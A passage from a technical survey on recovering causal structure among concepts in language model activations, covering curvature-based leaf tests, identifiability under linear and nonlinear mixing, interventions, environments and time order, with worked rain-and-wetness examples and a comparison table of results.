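At (0, 0) this curvature is −v₁² − v₂². At (1, 1) it is −5v₁² + 4v₁v₂ − v₂², and at (−1, 1) it is −5v₁² − 4v₁v₂ − v₂². The last two are equal only if v₁ or v₂ is zero, and they both match the first only if v₁ is zero. So the curvature is constant only in the z₂ direction, which makes z₂ the leaf. Since z₁ is not a leaf, it must have an effect, which can only be z₂.

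The test weakens as the relation between z₁ and z₂ gets closer to linear. In this example, the second derivative along z₁ has a standard deviation of 6. If z₂ depended on 0.1z₁² instead of z₁², the standard deviation would be 0.2. If the relation were linear, it would be zero, because J would equal minus the inverse covariance matrix at every point. Every direction would then pass the test, so the rotation problem would return.

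### Finding leaves through an unknown mixture

Welch, Zhang and Uhler (2024), in *Identifiability Guarantees for Causal Disentanglement from Purely Observational Data*, extend the leaf test to concepts observed only through an unknown linear mixture. They keep the nonlinear model with normal noise and assume x = Hz, with linearly independent columns in H and no measurement noise. They do not restrict the graph or require pure indicators, which are activation entries that each depend on a single concept.

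Because the mixture is linear, the derivatives for the concepts and the activations have a simple relation:

$$s_Z(z) = H^\top s_X(x), \qquad J_Z(z) = H^\top J_X(x)\,H .$$

(If the activations have more entries than there are concepts, they fill only a subspace, and the derivatives apply within it.) Changing the concepts along a direction v moves the activations along h = Hv, and the curvature is the same in both descriptions: hᵀJ_X h = vᵀJ_Z v. The auditor knows neither H nor v, but can calculate the left side for any h and look for directions in which it is constant.

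Welch and colleagues prove that h passes this test exactly when v involves only leaves. If v involves a variable that has effects, then some effect c of the variables in v causes none of their other effects. The curvature along v has the form aε_c + b, where a is proportional to the second derivative of f_c along v, and neither a nor b depends on ε_c. The curvature's variance is at least σ_c² times the average of a². This bound is positive unless f_c is linear along v. In the two-variable example, a is 2v₁².

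The proof therefore needs functions that curve in every direction. If slipperiness depended on the square of rainfall but only linearly on the amount of oil on the road, oil would appear to be a leaf even though it causes slipperiness.

The full procedure removes the leaves repeatedly:

1. Find all directions in activation space along which the curvature is constant. They form a subspace with as many dimensions as the graph has leaves.
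2. Construct weighted sums of the activations that do not change along any of these directions. These sums mix only the variables that are not leaves.
3. Treat the sums as new activations and repeat. Removing the leaves leaves the other equations unchanged, so the same model still applies, and the variables that only caused leaves are now leaves themselves.

Each round removes one causal layer. The length of a variable's longest path to a leaf determines its layer, so the leaves form the bottom layer.

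In the two-variable example, step 1 finds the second column of H, which is the direction in which the activations move when only z₂ changes. In the terms of the linear representation hypothesis, this is a steering vector for z₂. Step 2 gives a probe for z₁, since any weighted sum of the activations that stays constant along that direction can depend only on z₁. The procedure finds neither a probe for z₂ nor a steering vector for z₁.

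### What remains mixed

The main theorem is that, with unlimited data, each variable can be recovered up to a linear mixture with the other variables in its own causal layer and the layers above, but not with any in the layers below. The formal definition, as printed, rules out mixing within a layer, but the text and the proof allow it.

In the two-variable example, the auditor recovers z₁ up to its scale and sign. But z₂ cannot be told apart from z₂ + cz₁ for any number c, because

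$$z_2 + c z_1 = z_1^2 + c z_1 + \text{noise}$$

is also a nonlinear function of z₁ plus normal noise. With c = 2, for instance, the relation is a parabola with its lowest point at z₁ = −1 instead of 0, and nothing in the activations shows where the lowest point should be.

Because c is unknown, only the causal order of the variables is certain. The correlation between z₁ and the recovered variable is c/√(3 + c²), which could be anything between −1 and 1. The sign of the causal effect is also unknown. Raising z₁ from 0 to 1 raises the average of z₂ by 1, but with c = −2 it lowers the average of the recovered variable by 1.

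The noise terms are easier to recover than the variables. If the auditor fits a flexible curve to predict the recovered variable from z₁, the curve captures z₁² + cz₁ for any c, and the residual is the noise in z₂. Welch and colleagues' second theorem shows more generally that nonlinear regression on the higher causal layers recovers the noise terms up to a linear mixture within each causal layer.

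Observation alone cannot separate independent, normally distributed noise terms in the same causal layer. Suppose ε₁ and ε₂ are two such terms, with variances 1 and 4. The combinations ε₁ + ε₂ and 4ε₁ − ε₂ have covariance 4 − 4 = 0, and uncorrelated variables that are jointly normal are independent, so observation cannot distinguish this pair from a pair of original noise terms. For example, rain and a sprinkler that both wet the street could be in the same layer. If they have equal variance, "total water" and "rain minus sprinkler" would fit the activations as well as "rain" and "sprinkler" do.

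The causal layers also contain less information than a causal graph. A variable in a higher layer cannot be an effect of one in a lower layer, but the higher variable does not necessarily cause the lower one. Suppose rain causes wetness, wetness causes slipperiness, and oil on the road also causes slipperiness. Oil is in the same layer as wetness, one below rain, although rain has no effect on oil. The theorem allows the recovered oil variable to contain both rain and wetness.

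Mixing can also add arrows. In the chain from rain through wetness to slipperiness, suppose the auditor recovers wetness plus c times rain. Slipperiness depends on wetness, which equals the recovered variable minus c times rain, so rain appears to affect slipperiness directly. The theorem may understate what can be recovered in this case. With c ≠ 0, slipperiness is constant along one direction in the space of its apparent causes, which violates the condition on curved functions. The auditor might therefore recover wetness itself by looking for the c that gives the fewest arrows, but Welch and colleagues do not pursue this.

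### The algorithm and its results

With real data, the auditor has estimates of J_X at N sample points. Welch and colleagues subtract the average from each to get J̃_X and look for a direction h that satisfies

$$h^\top \tilde J_X(x^{(m)})\,h = 0 \ \text{ for } m = 1,\dots,N, \qquad h^\top h = 1,$$

and is perpendicular to the directions already found. The variance of the curvature along h is the average of the squares of the left-hand sides, so it is zero exactly when all of them are. This is a quadratic program with quadratic constraints, which standard software can solve for small problems. It replaces a search for the whole matrix at once, which is computationally intractable in general. With estimated derivatives no direction satisfies the constraints exactly, so they discard the quarter of the sample points with the largest J̃_X and use the smallest tolerance that allows a solution.

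Their simulations have four variables, each a sum of the squares of its causes plus normal noise. They rescaled every variable to lie between 0 and 1, because otherwise the variances in such simulations can reveal the causal order. With 2,000 samples and exact second derivatives, the results matched the theory. In a chain of four variables, the method separated all the noise terms. In a graph with two leaves, it separated the noise terms of the other two variables but left those of the leaves mixed.

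Estimating the derivatives from the data was much less successful. Welch and colleagues tried a Stein estimator, which uses similarities between sample points, and sliced score matching, which trains a neural network. The table gives the average absolute correlation between true and estimated noise terms in the chain, over ten runs:

| Samples | Exact derivatives | Stein estimator | Sliced score matching |
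|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| 5,000 | 1.0 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 10,000 | 1.0 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| 50,000 | 1.0 | 0.37 | 0.43 |

The estimates were no better than random mixing, since a random mixture of four independent noise terms has an average absolute correlation of about 0.42 with any one of them. Fifty times as much data did not help. Welch and colleagues conclude that the method still learns the variables, with lower accuracy, which seems generous. When they instead added noise to the exact derivatives, accuracy improved as the noise shrank, which suggests that the weak point is estimating the derivatives.

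### What labelled probes would add

The auditor can use labels to find the missing c. If the auditor has recovered z₁ and z₂ + cz₁, the true z₂ is a weighted sum of the two, possibly plus a constant. Three texts with exact wetness values would be enough to determine the two weights and the constant, and a probe fitted to many noisier labels estimates the same three numbers.

The sign and size of the causal effect then depend on the labels. Suppose the annotators unconsciously rate streets as wetter when a text mentions rain, so that their labels equal z₂ + 0.5z₁. The probe will reproduce this bias, and the estimated effect of raising z₁ from 0 to 1 will be 1.5 instead of 1. The leaf test cannot detect the error, because both z₂ and z₂ + 0.5z₁ pass it.

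The curvature test can also detect when a probe for a cause responds to its effect. Suppose the wetness probe is correct but the rain probe returns z₁ + 0.3z₂. Raising the wetness readout by one while holding the rain readout fixed now requires lowering z₁ by 0.3. The curvature in that direction has a standard deviation of about 1.3, whereas it would be zero if the rain probe were pure. Neither readout passes as a leaf, although one of them should. An auditor could therefore detect the error without true values for either concept, if the model's other assumptions hold. There is no such check within a causal layer, so telling rain from the sprinkler depends entirely on the labels.

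If every concept had a pure readout, the auditor could recover the whole graph without interventions. Rolland and colleagues prove that the causes of a leaf are exactly the variables on which its entry of the score depends, so the auditor could find a leaf, read off its causes, remove it and repeat. Assuming nonlinear functions and normal noise makes this result much stronger than the equivalence class that independence tests provide.

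Labels also give the recovered variables meaning. Moran and Aragam point out that a variable can be identifiable without matching anything a person would recognise, and that even a familiar word such as "size" could refer to physical size, file size or population. *Towards Causal Representation Learning with Observable Sources as Auxiliaries* (2025) uses known variables in another way, to help identify the hidden ones, but its theorem requires the mixing function to preserve volume. In the linear case, H would have to be a square matrix with determinant 1 or −1, and there is no reason to expect that of a language model.

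### When the assumptions fail

The leaf test needs normal noise because only the normal distribution has a log density with constant curvature. If the noise in a leaf followed a logistic distribution, which has a similar bell shape, the second derivative of the log density would be −0.5 at the centre and −0.21 two units away, so the leaf would fail the test.

Wrongly assuming that noise is normally distributed can also lead a method to infer the wrong causal direction. Montagna, Noceti and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Discovery with Score Matching on Additive Models with Arbitrary Noise*, give an example with two observed variables, X₂ = X₁^1.1 + N₂, where X₁ and N₂ are uniformly distributed. A standard method chooses the direction with the lower total entropy of the cause and the estimated noise. The correct totals are 2.708 for the true direction and 2.926 for the reverse. Calculated as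 though the distributions were normal, the totals are 3.061 and 3.001, so the method chooses the wrong direction.

Welch and colleagues also offer a leaf test that works for any noise distribution. They predict each variable from all the others and keep the residual. A leaf's residual is its noise term, and the leaf's entry in the score is a function of that residual alone. The test works for observed variables, and they expect that something similar could work for unknown mixtures, but leave it to future work.

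Noise may also fail to be additive. If wetness is harder to predict after heavy rain, the noise variance σ² depends on rainfall and so does −1/σ², so wetness no longer looks like a leaf. Whether noise is additive also depends on the scale of measurement. Ong, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unsupervised Causal Representation Learning via Latent Additive Noise Model Causal Autoencoders*, prove that if a variable with causes has additive noise on one scale, it has additive noise on another smooth, invertible scale only if that scale is a linear function of the first. For instance, if noise is additive in the log odds of rain, it cannot also be additive in the probability. If readouts track degrees of belief, the noise may not be additive on either scale.

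The guarantee does not hold when the mixing is nonlinear. Ong and colleagues show that a sufficiently flexible encoder can return z₁ and z₂ − f(z₁), which is the noise in z₂. These two outputs are independent, so the causal relation is lost. A weighted sum cannot subtract a nonlinear function of z₁, so Welch and colleagues' result depends on H being linear. Even so, Ong and colleagues report that their method tended to recover the causal structure of simulated scenes. In *Causal Representation Learning from Multiple Distributions*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2024) also note that many hidden representations can explain a single dataset equally well, so they use several datasets.

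Measurement noise in the activations causes problems even when the mixing is linear. If the auditor sees z₁ only with added noise, the uncertainty about z₁² given the measurement is skewed, so the distribution of z₂ given the noisy z₁ is no longer normal and its curvature varies. Wu, von Kügelgen and Blei (2026), in *Multi-Domain Empirical Bayes for Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations*, study noisy linear mixtures and observe that researchers have paid much more attention to identifiability than to estimation from finite samples. Their method assumes that the causal graph and the intervention targets are known and that the columns of H are perpendicular, but an auditor would have none of this information.

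### Second derivatives in thousands of dimensions

The simulations used four variables, while the activation vectors of even a small language model have thousands of entries. For a vector with 4,096 entries, J_X has about 16.8 million entries for every text. According to *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (2024), computing the full matrix takes one matrix-vector product per dimension, and each product takes about twice as much computation as evaluating the score. Each text would therefore require computation equivalent to more than 8,000 score evaluations.

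Testing one direction takes far less computation than calculating the whole matrix. According to *Maximum Likelihood Training for Score-Based Diffusion ODEs by High-Order Denoising Score Matching* (2022), multiplying the Jacobian by a single vector takes about as much computation as evaluating the score once. An auditor with a candidate steering vector for a concept could therefore check whether the curvature along it is constant. This shortcut does not work for a search over all directions. *Likelihood Matching for Diffusion Models* (2025) approximates the matrix by a diagonal plus a few extra dimensions, but the computation required still rises notably for large images, and an approximation might lose the variation that the test needs.

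More computing power would not solve the statistical problem. *An Overview of Diffusion Models* (2024) gives a bound under which the number of samples needed for an error of ε in the score grows as

$$\varepsilon^{-(D+2\beta)/\beta},$$

where D is the number of dimensions and β measures the smoothness of the density. With β = 2, halving the error takes 16 times as much data in four dimensions and 2²⁰⁵⁰ times as much in 4,096. These are general guarantees, and real data may be easier, especially if they have a simple structure. If the data lie in a subspace of d dimensions, another bound in the same overview grows as ε^−(d+5). For ten dimensions, halving the error would still take about 33,000 times as much data. Yakovlev, Markovich and Puchkin (2025), in *Implicit score matching meets denoising score matching*, prove that differentiating a learned score also gives accurate second derivatives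 without this explosion in D, as long as the data have few underlying dimensions.

Welch and colleagues suggest using pretrained score estimators, and something close to one now exists for language models. In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion models on one billion activation vectors from the middle layers of two Llama models, with 2,048 and 4,096 entries per vector. By learning to remove noise from data, diffusion models also learn the score of the noisy data. The longest training run took 5.6 days on a single processor. Luo and colleagues used the models to improve steering and find interpretable features, not to look for causal structure.

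It is unclear whether these models are accurate enough for a leaf test. For the smaller Llama model, the best diffusion model had a Fréchet distance of 0.53 from real activations, compared with 0.22 between two samples of real activations. But this measure compares only means and covariances, so a normal distribution that matched both would score perfectly, despite having constant curvature in every direction. In a more demanding test, Luo and colleagues added noise to the larger model's activations, used the diffusion model to clean them, and put them back. The language model's prediction loss rose by 0.05, compared with 0.20 for a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions. This shows that the cleaned activations keep most of what the language model uses, but it does not test second derivatives either.

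Probes can reduce the number of dimensions, since ten readouts have a 10 × 10 Jacobian however long the activation vector is. *Causal Ordering for Structure Learning from Time Series* (2025) describes a suitable method for observed variables. The method trains one denoising network, differentiates it to get the Jacobian, and masks each leaf it finds instead of retraining. It would require the ten readouts to behave like a complete causal model. If an eleventh concept affects two of the ten, their noise terms are no longer independent, and a concept affected by both rain and the missing concept may not look like a leaf, even if its own probe is perfect.

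## What interventions, changing conditions and time order add

Suppose that in the sprinkler example it starts raining on 60% of days instead of 30%. The street is still wet on every rainy day and on 20% of the others, so the mechanism for wetness hasn't changed. But the share of wet days that are rainy rises from 68% to 88%. An auditor with data from both periods has a reason to prefer rain → wet to wet → rain, because only one mechanism has to change under the first graph, while two have to change under the second.

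Datasets that share a causal graph but differ in some mechanisms or noise come from different *environments*. The differences may come from an intervention or from conditions that changed on their own. With a single environment, each concept stays mixed with others in its causal layer and the layers above, even if the relations are nonlinear. More environments can remove most of this mixing, and the auditor often doesn't need to know which concept changed in which dataset.

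### How an intervention changes the score

The density of the concepts is a product with one factor for each concept, p_i(z_i | pa_i). An intervention on concept ℓ replaces its factor p_ℓ with a new one, q_ℓ. All the other factors cancel in the ratio of the two densities:

$$\log\frac{p(z)}{p^{(\ell)}(z)} = \log\frac{p_\ell(z_\ell\mid \mathrm{pa}_\ell)}{q_\ell(z_\ell\mid \mathrm{pa}_\ell)} .$$

Only ℓ and its direct causes appear on the right-hand side. For example, if a city lays porous paving, rain and wetness contain all the evidence about whether a given day came before or after the change, and slipperiness adds none.

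Varici, Acartürk and colleagues (2023), in *Score-based Causal Representation Learning with Interventions*, used this fact to find concepts hidden behind an unknown linear mixture. The gradient of the log ratio is the difference between the two score functions. It is zero in every coordinate except those of ℓ and its parents. In the chain from rain through wetness to slipperiness, the pattern is:

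| Concept whose mechanism changes | Rain coordinate | Wetness coordinate | Slipperiness coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | changes | same | same |
| Wetness | changes | changes | same |
| Slipperiness | same | changes | changes |

An auditor who doesn't know H cannot see these coordinates. But the change along a direction h = Hv in activation space equals the change along v among the concepts, as with the curvature in the leaf test, so the auditor can search for directions along which the score stays the same.

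Take the two-variable example from the previous section, where z₁ is standard normal and z₂ = z₁² plus standard normal noise. In dataset A, an intervention raises the variance of z₁ from 1 to 4. In dataset B, a hard intervention makes z₂ standard normal whatever the value of z₁. The score differences from the ordinary data are

$$\Delta_A = \big(-\tfrac34 z_1,\; 0\big), \qquad \Delta_B = \big(2z_1(z_2 - z_1^2),\; z_1^2\big).$$

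The score doesn't change along v = (0, 1) in A. No direction has this property in B, because the two entries of Δ_B are not multiples of each other. The auditor can conclude that B altered the leaf and A did not. This argument works for any noise distribution and for both straight and curved relations, while the leaf test for purely observational data needed curvature and normal noise.

It also needs only first derivatives. A classifier trained to distinguish the ordinary data from an altered dataset estimates the log ratio of their densities, and the gradient of that estimate is the score difference. This is probably easier than estimating second derivatives, but still difficult. *General Identifiability and Achievability for Causal Representation Learning* (2023) compared exact scores with noisy estimates in simulations and concluded that the practical bottleneck was estimating the score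 difference accurately.

### From score changes to a causal graph

In *Score-based Causal Representation Learning*, Varici, Acartürk and colleagues (2024) turn this test into an algorithm. It takes one ordinary dataset and one altered dataset per concept, and it doesn't need labels showing which concept each altered dataset corresponds to.

1. Leave out one altered dataset and look for a direction along which the score stays the same in all the others. Such a direction exists only if the omitted dataset altered a leaf. Set that dataset aside and repeat with the rest, each time looking for a direction that is not a combination of those already found. The result is a causal order, from effects back to causes.
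2. For each pair of concepts in this order, check whether the earlier one has a direction that avoids the score changes of the later one. If it doesn't, the earlier concept is an ancestor of the later one, meaning a direct or indirect cause.
3. If the interventions were hard, use the independence they create to remove the remaining mixing.

From observation alone, the auditor in the two-variable example could recover z₂ only as z₂ + cz₁, with c unknown. The third step estimates c using dataset B, where z₂ is independent of z₁. There, the covariance of z₂ + cz₁ with z₁ is c times the variance of z₁, so the auditor can solve for c and subtract cz₁. A soft intervention does not provide this equation, because z₂ may still depend on z₁ in an unknown way.

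With one hard intervention per concept, the algorithm recovers the whole causal graph and every concept up to scale and sign, whether the relations are linear or nonlinear. With one soft intervention per concept, it recovers only which concepts are ancestors of which, and each recovered concept may be linearly mixed with its ancestors. The auditor would learn that rain affects slipperiness, but not whether it does so directly.

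Both results require that the intervention change the score of the target and the score of each parent, with neither change a constant multiple of the other. Hard interventions always satisfy this condition if the noise is additive, but soft interventions may not. For instance, in a linear model with normal noise, an intervention that makes wetness noisier without changing the effect of rain fails the condition because the two score changes are proportional.

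### How nonlinear the relations must be

Soft interventions can recover the whole graph if the relations are nonlinear enough. For an intervention on concept ℓ, let Δ_j(z) be the change in coordinate j of the score. The condition of Varici and colleagues is that no constants c_j, except all zeros, satisfy

$$c_\ell\,\Delta_\ell(z) + \sum_{j\in \mathrm{pa}_\ell} c_j\,\Delta_j(z) = 0 \quad\text{for every } z .$$

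In other words, no fixed combination of the target and its parents can hide the intervention. The condition must hold for every concept.

With additive noise, one can check this from the causal functions themselves. Let f be the function that determines the target from its parents before the intervention, and g the function afterwards. As Varici and colleagues showed in 2023, the condition fails exactly when there is a vector b and a number c, not both zero, such that

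$$b\cdot\nabla f(u) = c \quad\text{and}\quad b\cdot\nabla g(u) = c \quad\text{for all parent values } u .$$

Suppose slipperiness is wetness plus oil plus noise, and new paving halves both effects. Raising wetness by one and lowering oil by one leaves the average slipperiness unchanged both before and after the paving, so b = (1, −1) and c = 0 satisfy both equations and the condition fails. It would still fail if the paving changed the two effects by different amounts, because the gradients of two linear functions give only two constraints on three unknowns.

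If slipperiness depends on wetness² + oil² instead, the first equation becomes 2b₁·wetness + 2b₂·oil = c, which holds everywhere only if b₁, b₂ and c are all zero, so the condition is satisfied. Two-layer neural networks also satisfy it if their first layer preserves enough independent combinations of the parents. A single curve applied to a weighted sum of three or more parents does not, however sharply the curve bends. Relations between concepts inside a network may well take this form, with a threshold or saturation applied to a weighted sum.

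### The mixing that soft interventions leave

Even when soft interventions determine the graph, they may leave some concepts mixed with others. Concept A *surrounds* concept B if A directly causes B and everything that B directly causes. For nonlinear relations, Varici and colleagues prove that each concept can be recovered up to a linear mixture with the concepts that surround it.

*Learning Causal Representations from General Environments* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2023) explains the ambiguity with a chain of three variables. In the rain example, wetness surrounds slipperiness because it directly causes slipperiness, which has no effects. If an auditor recovers "slipperiness plus wetness" instead of slipperiness, the recovered variable is still a function of wetness and noise in every environment, so it fits the same graph equally well.

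Rain does not surround wetness in the chain, because it has no direct effect on slipperiness. If the auditor recovered "wetness plus rain" instead of wetness, slipperiness would depend on that sum minus rain, and the graph would need an extra arrow from rain to slipperiness. The auditor can therefore rule out the mixture. If rain did affect slipperiness directly, the graph would already contain that arrow, and the auditor could not separate wetness from rain.

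So every leaf that has causes stays mixed with all its direct causes. Jin and Syrgkanis prove that no method can remove this ambiguity using soft interventions alone. An auditor could know that wetness causes slipperiness and still need labels to learn the size or even the sign of the effect, as in the earlier example of z₂ + cz₁.

### When many mechanisms change at once

Altering exactly one concept per dataset is hard when the concepts are hidden. Varici, Acartürk and colleagues (2024), in *Linear Causal Representation Learning from Unknown Multi-node Interventions*, allow each dataset to alter an unknown set of concepts. Their method works because the score changes due to each altered concept sum. Suppose one dataset alters rain and wetness, a second alters wetness and slipperiness, and a third alters rain and slipperiness. Adding the first and third datasets' score changes and subtracting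 the second's leaves twice the change due to rain.

The auditor doesn't know which concepts each dataset alters, so the algorithm has to search for useful combinations. It can succeed only if a table with a row for each concept, a column for each dataset and a 1 wherever a dataset alters a concept has as many linearly independent columns as there are concepts. Four datasets that alter concepts 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 3 and 4, and 4 and 1 fail this test, because the first and third columns add up to the same column as the second and fourth.

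The guarantees match those for single interventions if a further condition keeps the effects of simultaneous interventions distinguishable. With additive noise, hard interventions recover the concepts and, if no effects cancel exactly, the graph. Soft interventions recover both up to ancestors. But the method assumes that every dataset that alters a concept's mechanism alters it in the same way. If one dataset doubles the effect of rain on wetness and another halves it, the score changes no longer cancel.

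Jin and Syrgkanis drop this assumption as well. In their general environments, every mechanism may change in every dataset, as long as the graph and H stay the same. Their theorem requires linear relations and independent noise components that all have different distributions, at most one of them normal. It also needs at least as many environments as concepts, and the strengths of the arrows into each concept must vary freely enough across environments.

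The result has a geometric explanation. In each environment, independent component analysis, a method for separating independent sources, finds for each concept a weighted sum of the activations that equals that concept's noise. The noise in rain is rain itself, up to scale, so its weights always point the same way. The noise in wetness is wetness minus some multiple of rain. That multiple varies between environments, so the weights span a plane containing the probes for rain and wetness. For slipperiness, they span the plane containing the probes for wetness and slipperiness. The two planes meet in a single line, which gives the direction of the probe for wetness. The probe for slipperiness can't be identified within its plane, which is another instance of the surrounding ambiguity.

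In simulations with 5, 8 or 10 hidden variables, their algorithm recovered the exact graph in about 80% of cases, but the results were sensitive to the threshold it used to count dimensions. *Linear Causal Representation Learning by Topological Ordering, Pruning, and Disentanglement* achieves the same guarantee while allowing noise distributions to differ between environments and to be identical within a single environment. It also requires linear relations.

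If each intervention alters many concepts, the number of datasets need only grow with the logarithm of the number of concepts, as Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026) prove in *Beyond identifiability*. For any two concepts, each must be altered in some dataset where the other is not. Five intervention datasets are enough for ten concepts if each concept is altered in a different pair of datasets. The result again requires the relations to be linear, and the interventions must remove all variation in the concepts they target. The auditor also needs further data in which the noise in each concept has changed by a different factor.

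Their theorem includes error bounds for finite samples, which are rare in this literature. They cite only one earlier bound for a comparable setting, by Acartürk and colleagues in 2024. That bound applies to unknown interventions on single concepts, and its error shrinks with the fourth root of the sample size, so halving the error would take 16 times as much data.

### When the mixing is nonlinear

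The results so far depend on x = Hz. In *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing*, Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues (2023) instead require the relations between concepts to be linear with normally distributed noise. Their mixing function can be almost any smooth function that never gives two sets of concept values the same activations.

Under these assumptions, the log ratio between an altered dataset and the ordinary one is a quadratic function of the concepts. Any rival explanation of the data must also produce quadratic log ratios, and Buchholz and colleagues show that its hidden variables must therefore be linear functions of the true ones. This reduces the problem to linear mixing, where one hard intervention per concept identifies everything up to scale and order, while soft interventions identify only which concepts are ancestors of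 which.

If neither the mixing nor the relations are linear, more data can compensate. Varici and colleagues use two different hard interventions on each concept. Both remove the target's dependence on its parents, so the scores in the two datasets differ only in the target's coordinate. This identifies the graph, and each concept up to an invertible function of itself. The auditor does not need to know which two datasets come from interventions on the same concept.

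Jiang and Aragam (2023), in *Learning nonparametric latent causal graphs with unknown interventions*, recover the graph without recovering the concepts. They use one unknown hard intervention per hidden variable, place no restriction on the form of the functions, and check which observed variables are dependent in each dataset. Some arrows stay undirected because, if two variables become independent after an intervention on one of them and it is unknown which, either could be the effect. A bigger obstacle for activations is that whenever two hidden variables are independent, the method needs an indicator of each that is independent of the other. If every concept affects every entry of an activation vector, no two entries are independent. Probe readouts that each reflect only one concept might meet the condition, but then the auditor would already have recovered the concepts.

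### What time order adds

When concepts change over time, their past values can partly replace interventions in showing which of two concepts causes the other at a given moment. Suppose rain and wetness are correlated at each moment, and earlier cloud cover affects rain but has no direct effect on wetness. If rain causes wetness, cloud cover predicts wetness but adds no information once rain is known. If wetness caused rain, cloud cover and wetness would be independent, because they would be separate causes of rain.

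*On the Identification of Temporally Causal Representation with Instantaneous Dependence* (2024) proves a general theorem of this kind, which Song, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*, restate for language models. Both the mixing and the relations may be nonlinear, and concepts may affect each other within a time step as well as across steps. The theorem has four conditions:

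1. The density is smooth and positive everywhere.
2. Each past concept takes enough different values that affect the later density in independent ways. With n concepts, the number required is 4n plus the number of links in the network described in condition 3.
3. The relations are sparse. Link any two variables in three successive time steps if they are dependent given all the others. No concept in the middle step may have a neighbour that is also linked to all its other neighbours.
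4. Any two linked concepts in the same time step have different sets of direct causes in the past.

The first three conditions identify each concept up to an invertible function of itself, if one chooses the explanation with the fewest links. The fourth makes the causal graph identifiable.

The sparsity condition is strict. Rain and wetness satisfy it if each depends on its own previous value and rain also affects wetness within the same step. But if rain in the previous step also affects wetness directly, because water takes time to drain, then rain is linked to every other neighbour of wetness and the condition fails. Condition 2 is also strict, since it excludes yes-or-no concepts.

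### Recovering concepts without the graph

An auditor who only wants accurate readouts can manage without interventions. *From Causal to Concept-Based Representation Learning* (Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) treats a concept as a direction in the space of hidden variables and uses datasets made by selecting inputs. One dataset might contain inputs in which the amount of rain is close to some value, while the other variables can change along with it. The number of datasets required depends on how many concepts the auditor cares about, whereas most interventional theorems require interventions that cover every hidden variable. For ten concepts in a network with thousands of features, the auditor would need far fewer datasets.

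Selecting texts by what they describe does not recover the causal graph. Texts selected for heavy rain also describe wetter streets, and texts selected for wet streets also describe more rain. Interventions remove this ambiguity because they set a variable's value instead of only observing it.

Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025), in *Identifiable Steering via Sparse Autoencoding of Multi-Concept Shifts*, use pairs of texts that differ in a few unknown concepts. Under linear mixing, subtracting one text's activations from the other's gives

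$$x' - x = H(z' - z),$$

so every concept that stayed the same drops out. Their sparse shift autoencoder explains each difference with as few directions as possible. If the sets of changed concepts vary enough from pair to pair, this recovers the directions without labels. They tested it on representations from Llama 3.1.

Causal relations can undermine the required variety. Suppose one more unit of rain always raises wetness by half a unit, and the pairs are written to reflect this. Whenever rain changes, the activations move by h_rain + 0.5h_wet, where h_rain and h_wet are the columns of H. In the sparsest explanation, this combined shift is a single concept. It may be useful for steering, since it moves rain together with its consequences, but it is wrong as a measurement of rain alone.

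The results compare as follows, with d standing for the number of hidden concepts. "Exact" means up to order and scale.

| Data | Mixing | Relations | Concepts recovered | Graph recovered | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hard intervention per concept | Linear | Any | Exact | Full | Varici and colleagues |
| One soft intervention per concept | Linear | Any | Mixed with ancestors | Ancestors only | Varici and colleagues |
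| One soft intervention per concept | Linear | Nonlinear enough | Mixed with surrounding concepts | Full | Varici and colleagues |
| Unknown sets of hard interventions, at least d datasets | Linear | Any, with additive noise | Exact | Full | Varici and colleagues |
| At least d general environments | Linear | Linear, non-normal noise | Mixed with surrounding concepts | Full | Jin and Syrgkanis |
| About log d datasets, each altering many concepts | Linear | Linear | Exact | Full | Lee and colleagues |
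| One hard intervention per concept | Nonlinear | Linear, normal noise | Exact | Full | Buchholz and colleagues |
| Two hard interventions per concept | Nonlinear | Any | Up to an invertible function | Full | Varici and colleagues |
| One hard intervention per concept | Any | Any, with conditions on the graph | None | All but some directions | Jiang and Aragam |
| Time series | Nonlinear | Sparse, with distinct past causes | Up to an invertible function | Full | Song and colleagues |
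| Data selected by concept value | Nonlinear | Any | Chosen concepts only | None | Rajendran and colleagues |
| Pairs that differ in few concepts | Linear | Any, if the changes vary enough | Directions of the changes | None | Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues |

### What could count as an intervention on a language model

Editing a prompt does not necessarily intervene on a concept. For the ideal reader who knows the sprinkler example, adding "the street is wet" to a text raises the probability of rain from 30% to 68%, and adding "it rained last night" raises the probability of a wet street from 44% to 100%. If an auditor counts both edits as hard interventions, the data imply an arrow in each direction between rain and the wet street, which no graph without cycles can fit.

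The edit should instead describe an intervention. If the text says that someone hosed the street, the reader's probability of wetness rises to 100% and the probability of rain stays at 30%, as it should if rain causes wetness. A graph recovered from such prompts would represent what the model has learned about the world, not the order in which the network computes. Changing the network internally is a separate kind of experiment.

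Such edits also alter more than the auditor's list of concepts, because the words about hosing add features of their own to the activations, such as people and garden equipment. Stating a fact outright also pushes the network's belief towards 0% or 100%, whereas the score methods need densities that are smooth and positive everywhere. Texts that give evidence of varying strength, such as an account from a witness who may be mistaken about the hose, would suit these methods better.

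Different corpora, such as news reports, novels and technical manuals, are closer to general environments, where many mechanisms differ and nobody has to choose in advance which ones. But Jin and Syrgkanis's theorem for such data covers only linear relations, and their result for nonlinear relations needs groups of datasets that each alter one concept. Zhang, Xie and colleagues allow nonlinear relations and broader changes, but their sparsity condition leaves each concept mixed with its neighbours, according to *Linear Causal Representation Learning by Topological Ordering, Pruning, and Disentanglement*.

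The assumption that all corpora share one graph is also doubtful. Weather reports tend to mention rain before its effects, while detective stories often mention the wet street first. If the relations between concepts in the activations follow the order of inference, the arrow between rain and wetness may point in different directions in the two corpora. H could also differ if the network represents the same concept differently in different kinds of text.

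Successive tokens are the natural choice for time steps, and Song and colleagues use them. At each token, they model the activations at one layer as a linear mixture of concepts. They also assume linear relations among concepts, because they want to model thousands of concepts and existing nonlinear methods handle only dozens or hundreds.

Attention makes the nonlinear theorem's sparsity condition hard to meet, since a token can draw on every earlier token, not just the last one or two. The theorem extends to longer delays, but including them adds links. Also, tokens' activations at the same layer are not computed from one another. If rain at one token predicts wetness at the next, both may come from activations in the layer below, which the model leaves out because it covers concepts at only one layer.

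## Concept graphs recovered from simulations and language models

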